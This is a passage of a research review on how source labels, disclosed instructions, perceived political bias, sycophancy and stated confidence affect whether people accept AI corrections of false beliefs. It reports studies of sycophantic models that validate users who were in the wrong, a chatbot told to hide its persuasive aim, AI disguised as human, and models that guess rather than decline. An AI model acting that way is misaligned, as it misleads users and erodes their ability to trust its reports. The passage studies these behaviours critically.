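| They were discussing the fire department with an AI | 187 | +0.8 | under 1% |

The AI label lowered belief by 5.9 points less than the human labels did (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2), though the difference in how many people crossed the midpoint could be due to chance. There was no detectable difference between the three human identities. A conversation labelled as AI still lowered belief by about 8 points more than the irrelevant conversation, which is why the paper's full title includes the phrase "despite being perceived as AI".

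People also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and as less of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In their statistical analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for most of the difference between the labels. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had been persuaded may have rated whoever persuaded them more favorably.

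#### How large is the label's effect?

The 5.9-point difference is probably too high. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human. The AI-label group had no equivalent screening, so similarly suspicious people remained in it. People who believe that a chatbot is a journalist may also be easier to persuade, as the researchers acknowledge.

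By a rough calculation, putting the 87 doubters back would narrow the gap between the labels to about 4 points if their belief fell by 7.1 points, like that of people who knew they were talking to an AI. The average fall in the human-label group would then be 11.0 points instead of 12.9. If the doubters' belief didn't change at all, the gap would be under 2 points, which could easily be chance. The gap would vanish only if their belief had risen by about 5 points.

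#### Why the two experiments disagree

The weaker deception in Boissin and colleagues' experiment is not enough to explain why they found no difference between the groups. Among the people in the expert group whose comments were clear, about two thirds thought they had talked to a human. If the human label had made a 6-point difference for those people and none for the rest, the groups would have differed by about 4 points. Assuming that answers varied about as much as in Ballot and colleagues' AI-label group, the standard error with 955 people would be only about 1 point, so the experiment would probably have detected that difference.

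Ballot and colleagues suspect that the topic is the reason. Health is personal, and people are especially wary of medical advice from machines, as the meta-analysis also found. Attitudes may also have changed as more people have had bad experiences with chatbots or read about their failures. But the two experiments differ in topic, date, model, participants and screening, so it's unclear which difference matters.

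The writing style is a less likely cause. The instructions for rewriting the AI's replies, included in the supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, call for the spelling and grammar errors of an expert in a hurry and forbid compliments or any acknowledgement of the reader's point of view. People under both labels got text rewritten this way. Curt, misspelled replies might seem odder from a chatbot than from a journalist, which would count against the AI label. But Boissin and colleagues used similar instructions and found no sign that human-like writing worked better under one label than the other.

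A third experiment, reported in *Artificial Influence?* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), falls somewhere in between. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. They talked to GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes, believing it was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson (Tech Policy Press, *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*). Their certainty fell under all three labels, except for Republican-leaning beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. According to Boissin and colleagues, the human-expert label was more persuasive than the AI label.

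Labels seem to matter little for political arguments too. In one experiment, people found messages on four policy proposals roughly equally persuasive whether the messages were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. Boissin and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found humans were not consistently better than AI at changing attitudes and behaviour.

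The debunking experiments therefore suggest that the AI label reduces the effect of debunking by 0 to about 6 points. None of the three found that the label helps. By comparison, removing the facts and arguments reduced the effect by about 7 points in Costello and colleagues' experiment. The label experiments are further evidence that people don't give up conspiracy theories just because they defer to a neutral machine. But in an interview in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin warned against concluding that the source never matters, and said the team planned to test an AI that people have reason to distrust.

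A larger fall in belief isn't always a better result, either. The AI's instructions, in Ballot and colleagues' supplement, classify the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory, but also state that it "remains highly disputed". The AI had to persuade people to stop believing whatever theory they had named. Participants who named the laboratory claim may have been reasonable to lower their belief less under the AI label.

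### AI fact-checks on news and social media

Most people who come across a correction online see only a short verdict attached to a post, so the source of the correction probably matters more than it does in a conversation.

Some research suggests that an AI label helps. Ballot and colleagues cite studies in which Republican partisans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they thought an AI had produced them. In another study they cite, fact-checks about COVID-19 provoked less motivated reasoning (arguing towards the conclusion one wants) when the label credited an AI instead of human experts. These findings led them to expect the AI label to help, but their own participants saw the AI as less neutral. People may see an AI as impartial when it sorts claims into true and false, but less so when it argues with them. Trust in AI may also have declined since the earlier studies.

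In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in which people judged information while also seeing the opinions of peers and experts. When the AI indicators were accurate, they made people better at telling true information from false and less inclined to share false information.

Indiana Public Media's *Think you’re immune to the influence of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people, in four groups, saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Fact-checks from humans made people better at judging which headlines were true and at sharing the true ones, but fact-checks from ChatGPT did not, on average.

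The effects went in both directions, which the average does not show. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it said it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more. It also made people more willing to share true headlines that it labelled correctly. Some participants could choose whether to see its verdicts. Those who chose to see them were more likely to share both true and false headlines, but more likely to believe only the false ones.

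The human fact-checks were more accurate than ChatGPT's, so the experiment compares accuracy more than labels. It doesn't show that people discount a fact-check because it comes from a machine. If they had ignored ChatGPT, its mistakes would have done no harm. The finding about uncertainty matters in practice because a reader may take "unsure" next to a false headline as a sign that the headline might be true.

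People can also absorb an AI's errors without any argument. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and had a slight bias towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers had a stronger bias. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more biased, and more so than people who saw other humans' answers.

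Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to the algorithm's exaggerated bias and partly to how people think of AI. This is another case of algorithm appreciation, which the meta-analysis would predict for this sort of impersonal judgement, but here the advice was wrong. Participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

### What to put on the label

A designer who hid the AI because of Ballot and colleagues' results would be deceiving users, who reasonably want to know whether a message comes from a person. Unlike users of a real service, everyone the researchers recruited had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. The researchers also told them the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

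Passing the AI off as human would probably also fail. Despite the backstories, delays and spelling mistakes, about a third of the people who would otherwise have counted in the human-label group (87 of 269) doubted that they were talking to a human after only three rounds of conversation. Over months of use, far more people would find out, and would then have good reason to distrust the service's other claims. Honesty seems to reduce belief change by a few points at most, and an openly labelled AI keeps more than half of the effect even in the least favourable experiment.

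So the label should say that an AI wrote the correction. The AI doesn't need human mannerisms, which brought no detectable benefit in Boissin and colleagues' experiment and make the label look false. If a doctor or professional fact-checker has checked the correction, the label should say so and say what they checked. People have more reason to accept a correction about a vaccine if a doctor has checked it. None of these experiments tested such a label, but it would give people true information about how reliable the correction is.

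Designers also shouldn't emphasize that advice comes from a machine. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people gave advice about 12 to 16 percentage points more weight when it was described as coming from "an algorithm", and the label could have the same effect on bad advice. Phrases such as "objective AI analysis" may therefore lead people to accept more wrong corrections as well as more right ones.

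An honest label also does not protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning people about AI-generated information beforehand made them trust it less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A small "written by AI" notice under a wrong correction will probably do no better.

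The effect of a label depends on the topic and the audience, so designers should test it on their own users. If both labels were true, a hospital could randomly show its radiologists either "AI finding" or "AI finding from a system tested on 10,000 scans" and count how many right and wrong corrections they accept under each.

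## What people take the AI's motive to be

Even with an honest label, people have to guess what the AI, or the company that runs it, is trying to achieve. Someone whose chatbot disputes the claim that the Moon landings were faked may suspect that it has instructions to change their mind, or that its maker favours the other political party. Or they may feel that it isn't on their side, as people often do when anyone contradicts them about a quarrel or a personal decision.

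Only some of these suspicions are good reasons to ignore a correction. A doctor who tries to persuade a patient to stop smoking is still right. A politically biased AI may be unreliable about taxes but reliable about the Moon. An AI that takes the other person's side in a quarrel may still be right about the facts.

### How suspicion weakens a denial

By the odds rule, a bare "false" carries less information if the AI would probably have said it anyway. Take the person who is 80% confident in a theory, and who thinks an honest chatbot calls false claims false nine times in ten and true claims false one time in ten. Suppose they also think there is a 50% chance that the company told the chatbot to deny every conspiracy theory, in which case it would always say "false". Averaging the two possibilities gives

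$$h = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95 \qquad f = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

After the denial, their odds fall from 4:1 to about 2.3:1 (4 × 0.55/0.95). Their belief drops only to about 70%, while a person without the suspicion would drop to 31%.

The denial also makes them more suspicious. They think the theory is probably true, so they expected an honest chatbot to deny it only 26% of the time, whereas one ordered to deny everything always would. Their suspicion that the chatbot has such orders should therefore rise from 50% to 79%. If it then denies an unrelated theory that they also consider 80% likely, their belief in that theory should fall only to 77%.

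A chatbot could avoid this problem by confirming a conspiracy theory that is true, such as that the CIA secretly gave people LSD. A chatbot instructed to deny every theory would never do that, so a single confirmation would rule out such an instruction, and the next denial would again lower the person's confidence in a theory from 80% to 31%. The person might still suspect that the chatbot was instructed to deny only certain theories. This is another reason to let an AI report what the evidence shows instead of instructing it to argue against whatever theory the person names. None of the experiments below tested whether seeing an AI confirm a real conspiracy makes people more receptive to its later corrections.

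### Telling people that the AI wants to persuade them

In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect on how much their belief fell. In more recent experiments on political opinions, such a warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by much more.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some people a short warning before they talked to an LLM. According to the warning, LLMs make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than accuracy, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI argued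 against each person's side, or for a randomly chosen side if they were near the middle.

Across both studies, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second study, some people also learned which way the AI would argue, but this had no detectable extra effect. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI overall, so it seems to have made them warier of being persuaded without turning them against the technology.

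The 48% may be too low. The AI mostly argued against people's first answers, so regression to the mean would look like persuasion. Suppose opinions moved 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, but regression to the mean accounted for 2 points of each. The warning would then have cut the real effect from 6 points to 2, which is a cut of two thirds rather than half.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed some people the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because an AI had already proved persuasive about them. The model was told to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. A third of participants saw no disclosure, a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label plus the instructions, including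 the one about hiding its aim.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The label and the AI's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked what they had been talking to, at least 98% of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. That rule protects people from being deceived about this, but in this experiment telling them didn't reduce persuasion.

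People who saw the instructions said they had argued back more, and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. They weren't detectably angrier. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it, so an organisation that runs an AI with embarrassing instructions risks damaging its reputation as well as having its correction rejected.

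It's unclear which part of the disclosure caused this. All three groups had read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so they had good reason to expect persuasion. The instruction to conceal the aim was probably more surprising than the aim itself, but the researchers always disclosed the two together.

Warnings don't always work, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on online shopping, some people read that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label next to those products. The paper concludes that such disclosures appear insufficient to make the AI's persuasion visible. Even when people were given a full explanation afterwards, the share who preferred their chosen book to a cash offer fell by only about 5 percentage points. Choosing a book may differ from defending a political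 opinion, since shoppers expect some salesmanship and have no earlier position to protect.

### A reputation for political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether an AI is less effective at correcting people after they read a reason to distrust it. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants reduce the number of jobs for everyone else. GPT-4.1 then argued against the belief for three rounds, with instructions to persuade the person while staying truthful.

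Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- A blank screen.
- A message that ChatGPT has biases, in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct.
- A message that its training data leans towards sources favouring the party the participant opposes.
- The same message about training data, with information about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

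On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen and by 0.86 after the message with the photograph, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The message about training data alone weakened the correction by 23%. Both messages weakened it more than the message about bias in no particular direction did, so people seem to care more about whether an AI is biased against them than about whether it is biased at all.

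The effect on complete changes of mind was larger. After the blank screen, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the photograph.

Some of this resistance is hard to justify. A Republican who thinks ChatGPT favours the Democrats has good reason to discount its criticism of tax cuts, since a biased AI would criticise them anyway. But the same person should give its criticism of rent control more weight than an unbiased AI's, since Democrats are more likely to support rent control. For example, if an AI that favours the Democrats rejects 60% of the false claims that Democrats like and 5% of the true ones, it is 12 times as likely to reject a false one as a true one, compared with 9 times for the unbiased chatbot in the earlier example. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the messages still weakened the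 correction after accounting for whether the mistaken belief matched the person's party. People seem to have distrusted the AI in general, without considering which way its bias would push it on the particular question.

People who had seen the photograph wrote more, and an LLM that compared pairs of transcripts judged them more argumentative but not detectably more dismissive. This resembles what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported after reading the chatbot's instructions. An AI can reply to objections, but in these experiments its replies didn't make up for the suspicion, and outside a survey a suspicious person could also end the conversation.

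The messages also made people slightly less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and slightly less trusting of AI in general. They could therefore lead people to reject later corrections, including accurate ones on topics where they have no reason to expect bias.

The effect of one short message may understate the effect of a lasting reputation. Most people who saw the blank screen had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics when the experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Trump and Musk have repeatedly called AI "woke", and a campaign on the left has urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. People who hear such criticism for years may become far more suspicious than people who read a single message. But the message had a similar effect on members of both parties, even though Republicans were already more likely to suspect ChatGPT of bias.

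### Does disclosing an aim cost less than a reputation for bias?

The result from Costello and colleagues suggests that people don't much mind an AI with an aim, but the other experiments don't support concluding from this that political bias is a bigger problem.

| What people learned first | Subject | How much smaller the change was |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would try to change their minds (Costello and colleagues) | Conspiracy theories | 17%, possibly chance |
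| The AI's politics leaned against theirs (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
| AI can be instructed to persuade or manipulate (Orchinik and Rand) | Political opinions | 48% |
| The AI's instructions, including to hide its aim (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | British policies | 50% |

The 17% reduction is very uncertain. A true reduction of 28% would also fit the conspiracy data well, so it is not yet clear whether disclosing an aim does less damage than a reputation for bias. However, Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that the effect in that data kept at least half its size.

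The wording of the disclosures may explain much of the difference. An honest expert might also say they will try to change your mind, so saying this about an AI doesn't imply that it will mislead anyone. But Orchinik and Rand's warning described manipulation and selective evidence, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that the AI was hiding something. Under the odds rule, these two disclosures give people more reason to think that the AI would have made the same argument even if it were wrong.

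The subject probably matters too. If an AI says that a rod held up the flag on the Moon, a person can check that claim whatever the AI's motive. A case for denser housing can consist entirely of true statements and still mislead by leaving out the best arguments against it. Someone who hears only one side can't easily tell what is missing, so a warning about selective evidence is more useful there. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. But the economic misconceptions lie between fact and policy, and no experiment has varied both the wording and the subject.

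#### When resistance is a good thing

Halving an AI's influence helps people when the AI is misleading them but does harm when it is correcting them. In the earlier example, a reviewer checking 200 programs accepted 36 of 60 right corrections and 8 of 20 wrong ones. If a warning halved both numbers, the reviewer would lose 18 right answers and gain 4, and their final accuracy would fall from 79% to 72%. A useful warning would reduce acceptance of wrong corrections much more than acceptance of right ones. None of these experiments compared true and false corrections under the same warning, so they can't show whether their warnings did this.

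A designer who hides the aim to avoid this cost would be relying on users never finding out. It would be better to give the AI instructions that can withstand disclosure. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI with instructions to inform people worked about as well as one with instructions to persuade them. The honest notice for such an AI would be something like this:

> This AI has instructions to describe the evidence for and against your view. If the evidence supports you, it should say so.

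People who believed this notice would have little reason to discount a correction. But a company could put the same notice above an AI with quite different instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audits. For political subjects, a designer could also publish how often the AI corrects claims popular with each party, and independent checks of whether those corrections were right. Equal numbers alone would prove little, since some parties' supporters may make more mistakes than others.

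### When the AI agrees with you

People also judge an AI's motives by whether it agrees with them, which can lead them to trust a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Users are bad at seeing this bias in their favour.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 LLMs 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had voted that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

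Agreement that is this easy to get isn't worth much. Suppose someone is 60% sure that they were in the right in a quarrel, and they think an AI would side with everyone who was right but only one in ten of those who were wrong. When it sides with them, their confidence should rise to 94%. If it actually sides with 51% of the people who were wrong, their confidence should rise only to about 75%. (This treats the forum's vote as correct, which it won't always be.)

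Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dilemma where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

| | First imagined-dilemma experiment | Second imagined-dilemma experiment | Real conflict |
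|---|---|---|---|
| How much more people felt "in the right" after agreement than after criticism | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| How much less willing they were to repair the relationship | 28% | 21% | 10% |

Participants' sense of being right rose by about 2, 1.5 and 1 points on the seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

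In the first and third experiments, people also trusted the agreeable AI's ability 6% to 8% more than the critical AI's, and its integrity 6% to 9% more. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, agreement and criticism had a greater effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying that the adviser was human detectably changed whether people felt in the right, although they trusted the supposed human more.

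These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so they cannot show how much agreement raised people's confidence and how much criticism lowered it. The researchers considered including one, but people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their opinion, others talked to one that challenged it, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

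*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the challenging chatbot still made people's attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than the control conversation did, while the validating chatbot made them 2.7 points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain. Rathje and colleagues also found that the challenging chatbot lowered certainty. So people can think a chatbot is biased because it disagreed with them and still be somewhat persuaded by it. A warning of bias before the conversation is different, because people then read every argument with the bias in mind.

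*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment as using models from three companies. Some chatbots gave facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots used facts, people's attitudes ended up more extreme after a validating chatbot than after a challenging one. Without facts, the two did not differ detectably. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Facts therefore seem to matter when a chatbot agrees with people, as they do when it debunks a belief, but the facts here were one-sided.

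Sycophancy is harder to notice than flattery because every example an AI gives can be correct while the person never sees the one that would prove them wrong. In an experiment where people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, a chatbot without special instructions behaved much like one told to give examples that confirmed the person's guess. People who used the chatbot without special instructions became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a perfectly rational person would become overconfident if they thought the examples came from the world when the AI had chosen them to fit the guess.

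The results from Cheng and colleagues and from Rathje and colleagues show that designers shouldn't judge an AI's corrections by how fair users rate them, because an AI could raise its fairness ratings by correcting people less often.

### Why disagreement moves people more on conspiracy theories

The challenging chatbot's 2.3-point effect on extremity looks small compared with the effect in the conspiracy experiments, where an AI disagreed with believers and lowered their belief by about 7 to 17 points more than an irrelevant conversation did. The comparison is rough because extremity and belief are different measures, but the difference in topic may explain part of the gap.

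Whether astronauts landed on the Moon is a factual question, and the AI can give someone who believes the landings were faked evidence they didn't have. Gun control depends partly on facts but also on values, which evidence can't settle. The AI may have even less to offer on a personal decision, such as whether to lend money to an unreliable brother. That question usually has no factual answer, and the person already knows the brother far better than the AI does. Often the AI can only disagree, and disagreement didn't change people's minds much about conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues removed the facts and arguments.

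People may not need evidence to accept an AI's agreement the way they do to accept its disagreement. Someone who has decided not to lend money to a relative has their own reasons, and an AI that agrees gives them no cause to look for flaws in those reasons. If it disagrees, they can dismiss it as a machine that doesn't understand families. This is only a guess. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, and in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreement and disagreement moved attitudes by similar amounts.

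An AI that thinks someone is wrong about a dilemma can still give them something specific to consider. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A reply such as "your brother repaid the last two loans, so what makes this one different?" points to a fact the person can check from memory, while "I think you're being unfair to him" gives them only the AI's opinion to accept or reject.

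## How sure the AI sounds, and what happens after it errs

An AI can write "The landings were real" or "I'm fairly sure the landings were real" and give the same evidence either way. The difference in wording helps people only if the AI is right more often when it sounds sure. If it sounds sure about everything, people can't tell from its wording which corrections to check.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. To measure it, researchers take all the answers an AI gave with, say, 80% confidence and count how many were right. Suppose two AIs each make 300 corrections, 100 at each of three confidence levels.

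| Stated confidence | Share right, well-calibrated AI | Share right, overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% |

The overconfident AI's stated confidence is 10, 15 and 15 points too high, or about 13 points on average. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error, and weight it by the number of answers at each level:

$$\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_{\text{levels}} \frac{\text{answers at that level}}{\text{all answers}} \times |\text{stated confidence} - \text{share right}|$$

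An AI's confidence labels can be perfectly calibrated and still not help people spot its errors. The overconfident AI is right 65% of the time. If it labeled every correction "65% sure", its calibration error would drop to zero, but nobody could use the labels to pick out the wrong corrections. Its actual labels are too high but informative, because its "95%" corrections are right more often than its "60%" ones. Researchers measure this separately as discrimination, which is the chance that the AI gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

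### Computed, written and perceived confidence

An LLM writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can read its confidence from those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For an open question, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true". Users normally see only the text, which may sound certain whatever the probability was, and form their own impression of how likely the AI is to be right.

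Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the computed confidence of three LLMs with the impressions of 301 Americans. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations of their answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The discrimination score, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' computed confidence but only about 0.6 for the readers' estimates. Readers therefore missed most of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were wrong.

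Readers also overestimated how accurate the exam answers were. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the two models that answered the exam questions got only 55% and 50% right. Readers had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard for the AI. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

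In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which the AI said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. People's estimates followed the phrase closely. They also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase). This is another reason to keep corrections short, since added length makes people trust wrong ones more. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken their effect.

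Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses where the phrase happened to match the model's computed confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The analysis only simulated the effect of matching, since nobody saw a full set of matched explanations.

However, people who answered the exam questions with the AI's help did not get more of them right when the phrase matched. Across the exam experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time on those same questions.

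An AI's wording can warn people that an answer is doubtful, but they still need a way to find a better one. Suppose an AI corrects 80 yes-or-no answers. It says "I'm sure" about 40 of the corrections, of which 36 (90%) are right, but not about the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Someone who can't check anything should still accept all 80, because even the doubtful corrections are more likely right than wrong. Someone with time to check 40 should check the doubtful ones, which include 16 of the 20 mistakes.

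### What people do with a hedge

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
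| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the much larger gap between "not sure" and "certain" is unlikely to be. If an AI is right half the time when it writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's", people who relied on it only 4% of the time would reject many correct answers.

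An experiment from September 2023 tested milder hedges in a more realistic setting. The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from an AI search assistant that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some people, the assistant opened some of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, it used an impersonal version, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

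People without the AI got 74% of the questions right, and people whose AI never hedged got 64%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the AI hedged in the first person and to 68% when it hedged impersonally, though the improvement to 68% could be due to chance. The unhedged AI lowered accuracy mainly on the questions it got wrong, where its users got 33% right, compared with 65% for people working alone.

The hedges helped even though they were poorly calibrated, partly because they led people to consult other sources. When the AI hedged in the first person, 34% of people said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search, compared with 23% when it didn't hedge.

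Whether an AI should hedge more depends on how accurate it is. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, hedging lowered people's accuracy by 3 points on questions the AI got right and raised it by 8.4 points on questions it got wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, hedging on every answer would raise people's overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would lose about 2.9 right answers in every 100 and gain 0.4. An accurate AI should therefore hedge only where it is more likely to be wrong.

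The AI's stated confidence also affects how confident people are in their own answers. When the AI hedged, people rated their confidence in their final answer 0.16 to 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale. This small drop is reasonable if the AI hedges when it is more likely to be wrong. But an AI that never hedges could leave people too sure of an answer they now consider their own.

People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the assistant again than people who saw none (2.9 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale), while impersonal hedges had no such effect. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal". A company that judges its chatbot by how many users return therefore has an incentive to remove the hedges that helped users most.

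When an AI system hedges a correction, it should also indicate which way the evidence leans. In an experiment described by Indiana Public Media, people believed a false headline more when ChatGPT said it was unsure about it. "This is probably false, but I couldn't confirm the date" is less likely to have that effect than "I'm not sure".

### How often leading models guess

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which made many more mistakes than current ones. Current models still often answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions that a model can answer or decline to answer. The firm calls the result a hallucination rate:

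$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

The formula leaves out right answers, so it measures what the model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly, not how often the model is wrong overall.

Late-2026 figures range from 4% to 59%. The highest is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The others below accompanied Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns show what the rates would mean in practice if every model got 60 out of 100 questions right, though the models' real scores differ.

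| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 3% |

On these assumptions, people should be much more suspicious of an answer from the first model than of one from the last, although both models give the same number of right answers. The first model's answers need a warning more often, but the guessing rate doesn't measure whether the model gives one.

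A very accurate model can also have a high guessing rate, which is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, the highest share of any model listed. It scored 43 on an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This implies it got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%, for a guessing rate of roughly 73%. A reader who mistook that for its error rate would think it was wrong about three times as often as it was.

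The hallucination rate can change a lot between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and it has since risen to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Different tests also produce very different numbers under the same name. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then 2%. A designer who wants to know how often an AI's corrections are wrong has to measure this on the subject in question.

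### Backing down under pressure

An AI may give a right correction and then withdraw it when the user objects. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven LLMs for this in a study published in *Scientific Reports*. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), they put each of 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", to a model 50 times within one conversation.

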